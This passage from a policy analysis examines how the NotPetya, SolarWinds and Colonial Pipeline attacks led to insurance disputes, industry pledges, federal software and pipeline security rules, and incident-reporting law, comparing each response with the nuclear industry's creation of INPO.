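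Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies for the year of the attack, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a deductible of $150 million. The policies expressly covered the destruction or corruption of data but excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Merck notified its insurers in July 2017. In March 2018, a month after the White House blamed Russia for the attack, most of the insurers that later took part in the appeal cited the exclusion. Merck sued that August. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. Merck disputed the attribution, but the courts never had to resolve that dispute.

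The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any act of ill will by a government. The trial judge rejected this in December 2021, and the Appellate Division upheld the ruling in May 2023. Under New Jersey law, an insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and judges must read exclusions narrowly. The appellate judges held that this exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a company supplying accounting software to civilian customers did not qualify, whoever was behind it.

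The judges also looked at how courts had applied similar clauses. A dairy plant outside Saigon lost its cover when a flare from a military aircraft set it on fire during the Vietnam War, but Pan Am kept its cover when hijackers blew up an airliner that had no part in any war. The trial judge added that the insurers knew cyberattacks had become more common but had not changed their wording. The Appellate Division declined to say which cyberattacks, if any, the old clause might exclude.

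By then, many of Merck's insurers had settled. The eight remaining insurers had about $700 million at stake, and in July 2023 the state's Supreme Court agreed to hear their appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reports that they settled in January 2024, just before oral argument in a case that could have set a national precedent. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

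Mondelez fought a similar case against Zurich, one of the eight insurers in the Merck appeal, claiming $100 million for damage that included 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops. A settlement was announced on 27 October 2022 (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*), but the parties did not disclose its terms (The Record, *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*). So outsiders do not know how much of either company's loss the insurers paid.

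### How insurers rewrote their terms

Insurers began to change their wording before these disputes ended. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms at Lloyd's of London, spent more than two years drafting model exclusions for stand-alone cyber policies, which cover only cyber losses. According to Insurance Journal's *Whither War and Cyber Operation Exclusions?* (2023), the drafters defined a "cyber operation" as a state's use of a computer system to disrupt or destroy information in another state's systems, or in systems located there. The exclusions apply when an operation does major harm to a country, and they range from a blanket exclusion to versions that exempt some losses. From 31 March 2023, Lloyd's required all stand-alone cyber policies sold in its market to deal with state-backed attacks, using either these clauses or others it had approved.

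Attributing a cyberattack to a state remains difficult. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* quotes a model clause under which insurer and customer weigh "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include an official finding by the government of the country where the affected computers are. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), a list of wordings that meet the Lloyd's rules, includes several from Zurich. Three of these give no method of attribution, and an underwriter that uses one has to explain to Lloyd's how it expects to decide who was responsible. In a fourth, the cyberwarfare exclusion does not apply if a state's attack affects only the policyholder. The association was still assessing new clauses in 2026.

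NotPetya would probably meet the new definition, since a state launched it and it did serious harm to Ukraine. It is less clear whether Merck's computers in New Jersey would have been covered, because Lloyd's lets insurers choose whether to exclude computers outside the country under attack, provided the clause specifies their choice. Outside Lloyd's, the old problem may return, because many cyber policies still use war exclusions close to wording from before the Second World War, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*. *Cyber insurance war exclusions, explained*, by the insurance broker Lockton, says insurers have rarely invoked these exclusions in cyber policies.

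The new clauses protect insurers from a loss too large to pay, but they do little for security. Cover depends on who attacked and how badly a country suffered, so being careful does not help a company keep it. The nuclear plants' insurer, by contrast, ties its premiums to INPO's grades.

### The Tech Accord and the Charter of Trust

Two groups of companies made public promises about cybersecurity in 2018. The Charter of Trust came first. Siemens launched it with companies including Airbus, Allianz, IBM and Deutsche Telekom at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February, the day after the White House statement on NotPetya. Its ten principles include responsibility for security at the highest level of management, security throughout the supply chain, products that are secure by default, and independent certification for critical infrastructure.

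In April, Microsoft and 33 other technology companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect all their users everywhere, not to help governments attack innocent citizens and companies, to help customers and developers defend themselves, and to work together on security. Cisco, Facebook and Oracle signed at the launch, but Apple, Amazon and Google did not. The accord has since grown to more than 150 signatories.

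NotPetya was at most part of the reason for either pledge. In February 2017, four months before NotPetya, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from state cyberattacks, and for technology companies to act as a neutral party. When the accord came out, he cited the previous year's devastating attacks, which also included WannaCry, a worm that struck hospitals and businesses in May 2017. Siemens must have been recruiting partners for the Charter before the governments blamed Russia. The founding signatories of both pledges were mostly companies that sold technology. They did not include Merck, Maersk, Mondelez or FedEx, which were among the companies NotPetya hurt most.

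Neither the Tech Accord nor the Charter of Trust inspects or grades its members, and neither has publicly expelled anyone. The Tech Accord's signatories promised to report on their progress, but they write the reports themselves. In recent years the accord has mostly published guidance and lobbied on cyber diplomacy, including the United Nations cybercrime treaty. The Charter has gone somewhat further. Its members agreed on minimum security requirements for suppliers, and in 2019 Siemens began writing them into new contracts. A supplier that doesn't meet them could therefore lose Siemens's business, although each member enforces the requirements itself. Such a contract would have been less effective against the maker of M.E.Doc, because the Ukrainian government required vendors in the country to use the software for their tax reports.

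### Blaming Russia and the victims' own security

The White House's four-sentence statement on NotPetya dealt only with Russia and the harm it had done. It did not mention unpatched systems, or that part of the malware came from the National Security Agency. Governments treated NotPetya as an act of aggression and followed with sanctions and indictments, which required nothing of the companies that had been running vulnerable networks. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, President Carter's commission examined what the industry had done wrong.

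The court cases did not examine the victims' security either. An "all risks" policy generally pays unless the customer committed fraud or other deliberate misconduct, so Merck's insurers had little to gain by showing that the company had been careless and much to gain by showing that Russia was responsible. The argument was about the meaning of "hostile". If the insurers had won, companies would have had a reason to guard against state attacks themselves, because no insurer would have paid for the damage.

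Governments had good reason to blame Russia, and better security would have kept few companies entirely safe. The malware arrived in an update from a trusted supplier, and many firms put off Windows updates because they feared breaking their own software. But the victims' choices affected how far the damage spread. WPP lost little because its systems were not fully integrated. Maersk could rebuild its network from its office in Ghana only because a power cut had taken that office offline. Crosignani and colleagues therefore recommended dividing networks into compartments, scrutinizing suppliers' security and always keeping at least one backup offline.

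## How SolarWinds led to security rules for government suppliers

The next major supply-chain attack after NotPetya also spread through a routine software update. In December 2020, the Texas company SolarWinds disclosed that intruders had hidden a backdoor in Orion, a product that many large organizations use to monitor and manage their networks. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, which was spying on federal agencies and companies. After NotPetya, the government had asked nothing of the companies whose networks failed. This time it was itself a victim, and it set security terms for its software suppliers, though it has since withdrawn the most important ones.

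### The tampered updates

The first break-in occurred as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The intruders began by inserting test code into Orion. In February 2020 they put malicious code into a file that SolarWinds then included in several updates, which customers could download from late March to early June.

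Once a customer installed the update, the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks, which helped it escape detection. It then gathered information about the customer's systems and, in some cases, sent it to servers the intruders controlled. The intruders used this information to choose targets, installed more malware on those targets' systems, and used legitimate accounts to keep their access for months. A cybersecurity company found the first evidence of the campaign in November 2020.

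### 18,000 customers and about 100 victims

SolarWinds had more than 300,000 customers, and about 33,000 of them used Orion. On 14 December 2020, the company told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed a version with the malicious code, Krebs on Security (2020) reported.

The intruders spied on far fewer organizations. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks, investigated with the FBI and the intelligence agencies. In January 2021, CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021) put the number of federal agencies with further intrusions at fewer than ten. A month later, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity, put the count at nine agencies and about 100 companies, according to MeriTalk.

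The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reports the estimate the company published in May 2021. SolarWinds said some customers had installed the update only on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the intruders. For servers that were online, it examined a sample of DNS data, which records the internet addresses computers look up, and found that very few had communicated with the intruders. The company stood to benefit from a low number and was extrapolating from a sample, but Neuberger's count is close to its estimate. Hers may be slightly higher because the intruders also used other ways in. On either count, roughly one in 180 of the customers who may have installed the update became a target.

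### Why SolarWinds was not a founding disaster

Three Mile Island was a founding disaster, an event that leads an industry to create a safety institute. SolarWinds lacked most of what made that accident frightening. The intruders read and copied information but left their victims' systems running, and the public saw no outages, shortages or injuries. GAO concluded that the intruders could have done far more destructive things with their access, but they used it for espionage.

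The public also never learned much about what the intruders took. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reported that they had complete access to files and email at the organizations they breached, but official accounts did not list what they had copied. The agencies had good reasons to withhold a list, since it would have shown Russia how much the investigators knew, but without one the public had nothing specific to be angry about.

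Even within the government, many agencies did not classify SolarWinds as a "major incident", which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defined mainly as one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public confidence, or as a large breach of personal data. According to SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*, 19 agencies did not report it as one. Two of them had found no sign that the intruders had reached their systems or data, and 16 gave no further explanation.

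The attack also did not threaten the rest of the software industry. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or shut down the affected Orion products and left competitors' network tools alone. Then in March 2021 Microsoft reported that hackers were breaking into its Exchange email servers, through flaws that put about 400,000 customers at risk. The White House later linked those hackers to China's Ministry of State Security. Officials had to deal with this second emergency, which involved a different vendor, country and kind of weakness, while they were still responding to SolarWinds.

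### The 2021 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), on 12 May 2021. Planning for it predated the attack on Colonial Pipeline earlier that month. In March, an official on the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021) said that the review of SolarWinds had found significant gaps in federal agencies' defences, and that the administration had already settled the main parts of a plan to modernize them. Much of the order therefore deals with the government's own networks. It also created the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) and assigned it SolarWinds as its first case, though the board never reviewed the incident.

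The order's fourth section covers software suppliers. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, to describe secure practices for developing software. These include keeping the systems used to build software separate from the rest of the network, requiring more than a password to log in, checking code for known flaws before each release, recording where code came from, and giving outsiders a way to report flaws.

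Suppliers would also provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a product. When somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used component, buyers can check these inventories to see which of their products contain it. An SBOM would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the intruders hid it in one of the company's own files. The rule about separate build systems addressed the attack more directly.

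Finally, suppliers would have to attest that they followed the practices. Shalanda Young, the director of OMB, turned this into a working rule 16 months later. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022) required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from a software producer before using its product. The producer had to name the products covered and declare on a standard form that it followed the practices. The rule applied to new software and major new versions of existing software.

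A company that could not vouch for every practice could still sell its software if the agency was satisfied with its explanation. The company had to list the missing practices, describe how it was reducing the risk in the meantime, and draw up a plan to fix them. Neither side was allowed to publish these documents. Agencies could demand an outside assessment for critical software, and a producer could offer one instead of its own statement. But the basic requirement was only that companies report on their own practices, whereas INPO sends inspectors to check.

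The rule was also slow to take effect. Young gave agencies 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and a year for the rest, but the process was not in place across the government until 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). The order's toughest penalty probably never took effect. Agencies were supposed to remove noncompliant products from the big contracts through which much of the government buys, but only after officials amended the federal procurement regulations. A rule on supply-chain software security was still on the regulatory agenda in the Federal Register (2024), and in January 2025 Biden again ordered officials to draft contract language on attestations.

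### Why the government used its purchasing power

A president can tell federal agencies what to buy without asking Congress for a new law. Young relied on existing statutes, chiefly one from 2014 that lets OMB set information security rules for agencies. Her memorandum required agencies to use only software whose producers attested to following secure development practices. It placed no requirements on companies that did not sell to the government.

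The administration hoped to reach those companies' customers anyway. Vendors usually sell much the same product to everyone, so a company that changed how it built software for the government would probably do the same for banks and hospitals. The law firm Sidley (2021) saw improving commercial software as a clear purpose of the order, and quoted a White House official on the federal government's power to set terms for suppliers through its purchasing.

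The government's power as a buyer has limits, though. Agencies run on commercial software that they cannot easily replace, so they would struggle to carry out a threat to stop buying from a major vendor. The order allowed extensions and, in exceptional circumstances, waivers. A new president can also easily undo rules that a predecessor made without Congress.

### How the requirements came apart

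In his last order on the subject, signed four days before he left office, Biden tried to have the attestations checked. He wrote in the order (Federal Register, 2025) that some suppliers committed to good practices yet left well-known, exploitable flaws in their software. Suppliers would have to send CISA evidence along with their attestations. CISA would check that every attestation was complete and test a sample of them against the evidence. The national cyber director would publish the results, naming the companies and software versions, and could refer failures to the attorney general.

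This would have been the closest software suppliers came to outside inspection, although CISA would have examined documents rather than visited companies. It would have been harsher than INPO in one respect, because INPO's grades stay within the industry. President Trump cancelled the scheme in June 2025, before it started, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025).

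The attestation requirement itself lasted seven months longer. On 23 January 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) cancelled Young's memorandum and a companion to it. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also faulted them for ignoring insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep complete inventories of their software and hardware and set their own policies for judging suppliers. They may keep using the attestation form and require SBOMs in their contracts, but they don't have to.

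Hayden and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the electric grid's standards, but they proposed an industry institute, whereas Vought let each agency use its own judgement. He was right that nobody had shown that attestation made software safer. But the process had run across the government for two years at most, and the administration had already cancelled the checks that might have tested whether it worked.

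Some of the 2021 programme survives. Neither the June 2025 order nor Vought's memorandum repealed Executive Order 14028, and NIST's guidance on secure development remains available. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the earlier materials as now discretionary. The SC Media article *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* describes it as odd that Vought endorsed tools he had made optional. Morrison Foerster expects more uncertainty for vendors, since one agency may ask for the form and another may not. The 2021 order also had NIST develop a security label for internet-connected consumer devices. Trump kept a version of that idea in his June 2025 order, which calls for procurement rules requiring such devices sold to the government to carry the US Cyber Trust Mark by January 2027.

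### What happened to SolarWinds

SolarWinds survived the attack and kept most of its customers, although its shares lost more than a third of their value in the week after the disclosure. In 2025 the private equity firm Turn/River Capital bought the company for about $4.4 billion. Investors had valued it more highly before the attack, but the two values are not directly comparable because SolarWinds spun off part of its business in 2021.

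The government did pursue SolarWinds through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can punish a listed company for misleading investors about its security but does not regulate the security of software. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for securities fraud. Crowell & Moring's *US Federal District Court Judge Dismisses Much of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* reports that two customers had incidents involving Orion before December 2020, one of them in October, and that Brown connected these incidents after a third customer took Orion's code apart and found the cause. SolarWinds then prepared its first public report.

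In July 2024 the judge threw out most of the case but let a narrow fraud claim over certain security disclosures go forward, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). A year later the two sides told the court they had reached a settlement in principle, subject to the commissioners' approval. Instead, on 20 November 2025, the SEC dropped the rest of the case "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims again.

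SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the commission dismissed the case at its discretion and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Nobody has explained publicly what changed between July and November. Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds* notes that the SEC had earlier said it would go to trial, and that its new enforcement director, Margaret Ryan, signed the filing herself, which is unusual. SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees. The law firm Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025) says the dismissal might signal a change in how the SEC enforces such cases.

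### What other vendors could learn

Other vendors could see that a company could survive even a notorious security failure. SolarWinds lost market value, paid legal fees and suffered years of bad publicity, but no court found it liable in the SEC's case. The agencies and companies that the intruders spied on bore much of the cost of the breach.

Vendors could also see SolarWinds as unlucky. A foreign intelligence service had patiently targeted it, and Biden's January 2025 order said that secure development practices alone would not stop an attacker with a state's resources. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the utilities concluded that the whole industry's approach to safety was at fault.

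The lawsuit may even have discouraged candour. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared security chiefs would stop recording weaknesses if the SEC could use their honest internal risk assessments against them. INPO had dealt with a similar fear by showing each report only to the plant's owner, but security chiefs at software companies had no such protection. The dismissal probably eased the fear, but it did not create a confidential place to report problems.

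Software vendors did not set up a body to inspect one another after SolarWinds. Peer inspection would have meant showing competitors their source code and build systems, which raises a concern similar to Bromwich's about oil companies, which he expected to guard the technology on their rigs. Young accepted outside assessments from firms certified under a federal programme for cloud services or approved by an agency, not from fellow vendors. Trump's June 2025 order kept a plan for NIST to work with a consortium of companies, but the consortium's job is to help write guidance on secure development.

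## How Colonial Pipeline led to mandatory pipeline security rules

In May 2021, five months after SolarWinds disclosed its breach, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages across the southeastern United States. The attack came much closer than NotPetya or SolarWinds to the kind of disaster that leads an industry to found a safety institute. The failure was at one company, drivers could see the shortages at filling stations, and the public was alarmed within days. Political scientists would call it a focusing event, a sudden, rare and visible harm that puts a problem on the public agenda. Three weeks later, the federal government issued its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines, but the pipeline companies did not found an institute.

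### Why Colonial stopped the pipeline

Colonial runs the country's largest refined-fuel pipeline, a 5,500-mile system that carries other companies' gasoline, diesel and jet fuel from Gulf Coast refineries as far as New York Harbor. Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a House committee that the employee alerted the control-room supervisor, who ordered a halt (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). Staff began closing the pipeline at about 5:55 and had finished by 6:10, cutting off some 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C. The supervisor did not need permission, because anyone at Colonial may stop work they think is unsafe.

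The ransomware was in the office network, which is separate from the network that controls the pipeline. Staff stopped the flow because they did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and they wanted to keep it out of the control network. They also could not rule out a physical attack, so in the following days employees drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting the line, and found no damage. By June, investigators from the security firm Mandiant had found no evidence that the intruders had reached the control network. Blount still defended the shutdown, telling senators that even a one percent chance that they had reached it would have justified stopping the flow.

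Colonial also needed some of its office systems before it could restart the whole line safely. The transcript of the 8 June Senate hearing, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2022), records that staff ran small sections by hand but judged that repairing the computers would be quicker than running everything manually. Many of the people who remembered how to run the line manually had retired. The pipeline began returning to service on the evening of 12 May, about five and a half days after the shutdown. The entire system had never been down before, except for a couple of hours at the start of 2000.

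The intruders, a Russia-based criminal group called DarkSide, had got in through an old account on Colonial's virtual private network, which lets staff connect from outside the office. Colonial had not meant the account to be in use, and its security tests had missed it. The account required a complicated password but no second proof of identity. DarkSide copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then locked the systems.

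Colonial's emergency plan did not cover ransoms. On 8 May the company paid 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million, although it knew the FBI advises against paying. Joseph Blount, its chief executive, said he wanted every available tool for restarting the pipeline. The decryption key did not work perfectly, and a month later Colonial was still restoring seven of its finance systems. The Justice Department recovered 63.7 bitcoin, or 85 percent of the ransom.

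### Shortages and prices

Colonial carried about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel, roughly 100 million gallons a day. The Southeast was especially exposed. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), the region relies mainly on pipelines because no refinery between Alabama and the mid-Atlantic makes much transportation fuel.

By the afternoon of 12 May, 65 percent of North Carolina's filling stations had outages, as did 43 or 44 percent of those in Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia, according to GasBuddy figures reported by Good Morning America (2021). Four states had declared emergencies. The head of petroleum analysis at GasBuddy, which tracks fuel prices, told Hart Energy that more than 16,000 of the country's 150,000 stations were without fuel at the peak. Recovery took longer than the shutdown had. Claims Journal's *US Gas Stations Still Shut, Prices at 7-Year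 High* (2021) counted 11,667 stations still without fuel on 17 May, when Colonial said it was back to normal.

Drivers made the shortage worse. Demand rose by 14 percent in a week, and panic buying emptied stations in some places that the pipeline does not serve. Blount told senators about people filling garbage bags with gasoline and fighting in line.

The shutdown raised gasoline prices less than the headlines suggested. The national average for regular reached $3.03 a gallon on 17 May, its first time above $3 since 2014, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Average US retail gasoline price exceeds $3/gal* (2021). But in the Lower Atlantic states, where most of the shortages were, the price rose 10 cents that week, to $2.88. EIA's *U.S. average gasoline prices before Memorial Day are the highest since 2014* (2021) put the national average at $3.02 on 24 May, 12 days after the pipeline restarted.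 Most of the increase since the previous spring, when the pandemic had kept people off the roads, therefore had other causes.

### Voluntary guidelines and a staff of five

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, had overseen pipeline security since 2001. It published voluntary guidelines and reviewed companies that agreed to a review. In 2018 GAO reported that the branch responsible had 14 staff in 2013 and one in 2014. The branch had six from 2015 to 2018, according to GAO's 2019 testimony, and five in February 2019, according to FCW's *TSA's pipeline security team has five employees* (2019). TSA officials told GAO that they could not carry out more reviews without more staff.

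The guidelines also left companies to decide which of their facilities were critical. The 2018 audit found that at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had identified none, HSToday reported. GAO thought unclear criteria might be part of the reason. TSA reviewed critical facilities separately, so a company that identified none probably avoided those reviews.

The Natural Gas Council, a group of trade associations, said that flexible guidelines let companies "stay ahead of emerging threats" and disputed GAO's finding of significant weaknesses, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report calls for reforms in TSA's pipeline security program* (2018).

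Colonial had not yet undergone TSA's voluntary cybersecurity review when DarkSide attacked. Blount told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the pandemic and an office move had delayed the review, and denied that the company had refused it. He doubted that it would have found the old account, since it relied on a questionnaire and the reviewers did not examine the company's systems. If he was right, a larger TSA staff doing the same reviews would not have prevented the attack.

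The voluntary system also left each company to decide how much security was worth paying for. Senator Maggie Hassan asked Blount whether Colonial had considered the possible cost to consumers or the economy when it made such decisions. He said the company had not approached it that way, but that its board had never refused money for security. Colonial had spent more than $200 million on its computer systems in five years. It had paid its owners $670 million in 2018 alone, more than it earned that year.

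### Two directives in ten weeks

TSA could act quickly because an existing statute already gave it the power to issue binding orders. It used that power in *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021), which took effect on 28 May and applied to pipelines and liquefied natural gas facilities that TSA had identified to their owners as critical. According to Security Magazine (2021), companies had to report confirmed and potential incidents to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator available at all hours, and compare their practices with TSA's recommendations. They had 30 days to report any gaps and how they would fix them.

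TSA's *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements for critical pipeline owners and operators* (2021) announced a second directive on 20 July that required operators to put specific protections in place and to plan for an attack. The first directive had not required any particular network protections. TSA issued both directives without the public comment period that normally precedes a federal rule.

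Blount had welcomed mandatory standards at the June hearing, particularly for smaller and less sophisticated companies. Other operators found the second directive too detailed and wanted to choose their own methods, as the Natural Gas Council had in 2018. A year later TSA largely conceded. It revised the directive with "extensive input from industry stakeholders" to set goals and let companies decide how to reach them, according to Security Magazine's *TSA updates cybersecurity requirements for pipeline owners and operators*.

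This change was reasonable because pipeline companies use different equipment, and a control system that runs a pipeline around the clock may have no safe time to restart for an update, while an office computer can install one overnight. Outcome-based rules are harder to enforce, though, because an inspector has to judge whether a company's method works. INPO handles the same difficulty by sending inspectors who have run plants themselves to spend two weeks on site.

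TSA tightened the flexible version in July 2023, adding more detailed requirements for testing, reporting and documentation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2023). Later renewals included TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024). The edition that took effect in May 2025 requires each operator to identify its critical computer systems and write a plan for protecting them, according to Dragos' summary, *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). The plan must cover access controls, continuous monitoring, and barriers between parts of the network.

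A directive of this kind is temporary, and TSA has to keep renewing it. In November 2024 the agency proposed a permanent rule for pipelines and railroads, which would have put the requirements through public comment. More than a year later, TSA was still relying on the directives. TSA (2026) described the second series as mandatory in paperwork dated that January, alongside the older review programme, which was still voluntary.

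### Whether the rules made pipelines safer

The requirement to separate office and control networks addresses the reason Colonial stopped. An operator that is confident an infection in its office network cannot reach the controls may be able to keep pumping while it cleans up. It would still need a way to operate without its office systems, which Colonial did not have for the whole line. The requirement to control access is a less certain remedy, because a company can add a second login step only to accounts it knows about.

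There is little public evidence on how well the rules have worked. Operators send their plans and test results to TSA, which does not publish them. TSA could learn a good deal by comparing successive results from the same company, but outsiders have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's figures for unplanned outages.

Complete pipeline shutdowns, like reactor meltdowns, are too rare to show whether the rules work. Colonial's pipeline had run for 57 years with only one complete shutdown before 2021. The number of intrusions that operators catch in their office networks would be a better measure, but a rise in reported intrusions could mean either more attacks or better detection.

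### The incident-reporting law

The Colonial attack also exposed a gap in what the government knew about attacks. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, had testified that he did not think the company would have contacted his agency if the FBI had not brought CISA in. Blount disputed this at the Senate hearing, saying the FBI had promised to include CISA on a call that day and that Colonial would otherwise have called it directly. Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the committee, was already working on legislation to make sure CISA received information about attacks.

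Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to concerns that arose after SolarWinds and Colonial, and says fear of cyberattacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency. The law calls for companies in critical sectors to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. If the ransom rule had applied in 2021, Colonial would have had to report its payment by 9 May.

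These duties begin only when CISA has issued a final rule defining who must report and what counts as an incident. Its proposal of April 2024 would have covered about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* (2026) reported that many comments asked CISA to narrow the proposal, clarify its terms, and align it with the reports companies already had to file with other agencies. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security then delayed CISA's meetings with industry in the spring of 2026, and CISA missed its own target that September.

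CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still going on as of 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a law firm's note in the National Law Review, gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Critical pipelines had a reporting duty three weeks after the Colonial attack, but the general duty had still not begun after five and a half years. The pipeline directives covered a short list of companies under an existing power, while CIRCIA needed a new law, a public comment period, and definitions that would suit both hospitals and chemical plants.

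### What the pipeline companies did themselves

The pipeline industry already had voluntary standards and could share warnings through the oil and gas industry's ISAC. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, published a new edition of its cybersecurity standard for pipeline control systems in August 2021. When Senator Ron Johnson asked whether Colonial belonged to the ISAC, Blount did not know. The chief executives of nuclear utilities all know they belong to INPO because it holds a yearly meeting on grades.

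In the days after the attack, Colonial told its trade groups what it could and gave technical details to the FBI and CISA, which passed some of them on to other operators. It called in Mandiant on the day of the attack to investigate and help restore its systems, and later hired two more security firms, Dragos and Black Hills, to strengthen its defences. These firms probably knew more about computer intrusions than engineers from another pipeline would have, but they worked for Colonial and could not embarrass its managers in front of their peers.

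At the hearing, Johnson proposed something resembling INPO. He doubted that the government could keep standards up to date, and suggested private certification, with audits every six months and insurance rates based on the results. This would have combined inspections like INPO's with the kind of financial incentive that NEIL gives nuclear plants. Blount called these "very good thoughts," then talked about partnership with the government and pressure on countries that shelter criminals.

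### Fast regulation or no shared fate

One explanation for the lack of an institute is that TSA acted before the pipeline industry felt a need for one. By the time an industry committee could have drafted a plan, companies were busy complying with federal orders. The railroads had a similar experience. Thomas Farmer of their trade association told a House committee in November 2021 that they had sent TSA a detailed cybersecurity proposal that summer and got no answer, according to Progressive Railroading's *TSA's new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR's Farmer tells Congress*. However, the proposal was for government and industry to work together, and the report of his testimony does not mention railroads inspecting one another.

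The nuclear case counts against this explanation. The NRC already regulated reactors in 1979 and became stricter after the accident, but the utilities still founded INPO. They began planning it within about two months of the accident, before they knew what the government would require. A demanding regulator gave them a reason to cooperate. TSA's early orders might have done the same for pipeline companies if the agency had held to them, but operators won more flexible rules within a year by dealing with TSA directly. Regulation may therefore have weakened the motive for an institute, more because companies could negotiate the rules than because the rules came quickly.

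The lack of a shared fate explains more. Three Mile Island made people afraid of reactors, whereas Colonial's shutdown reminded them how much they needed pipelines. Senator James Lankford told Blount that the lines at gas stations were a warning of what would happen if the country did not maintain and expand its pipeline network, and complained that two months earlier people had been talking about having fewer pipelines. Senator Josh Hawley pointed out that tens of millions of people had little choice but to rely on Colonial. Neither remark would have made other pipeline companies worry about their future.

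The directives also applied to other operators, so Colonial's failure cost them money. But the cost of complying was bearable, and companies that charge regulated rates could eventually pass some of it on to customers. The senators criticized Colonial's defences but largely treated the company as the victim of a crime, as Johnson told Blount directly. The known weakness was one forgotten account, so a competitor could search its own network for similar accounts without questioning the industry's whole approach to security.

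Slower regulation would probably not have produced an institute. Local electric distribution utilities had no federal cybersecurity standards after 2014, yet they did not take up the proposal to inspect one another. If TSA had done nothing in 2021, the most likely result would have been a revised industry standard and a public pledge like the one technology companies made after NotPetya.

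## The Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2026

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) through Executive Order 14028, which he signed five days after Colonial shut its pipeline. The board's members, government officials and company experts, studied major cyber incidents and published their findings. They completed three reviews, the last of which led Microsoft to promise an overhaul of its security. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed every member. The seats were still empty in November 2026, when several large computer systems failed within a week.

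### A panel modelled on air-crash investigators

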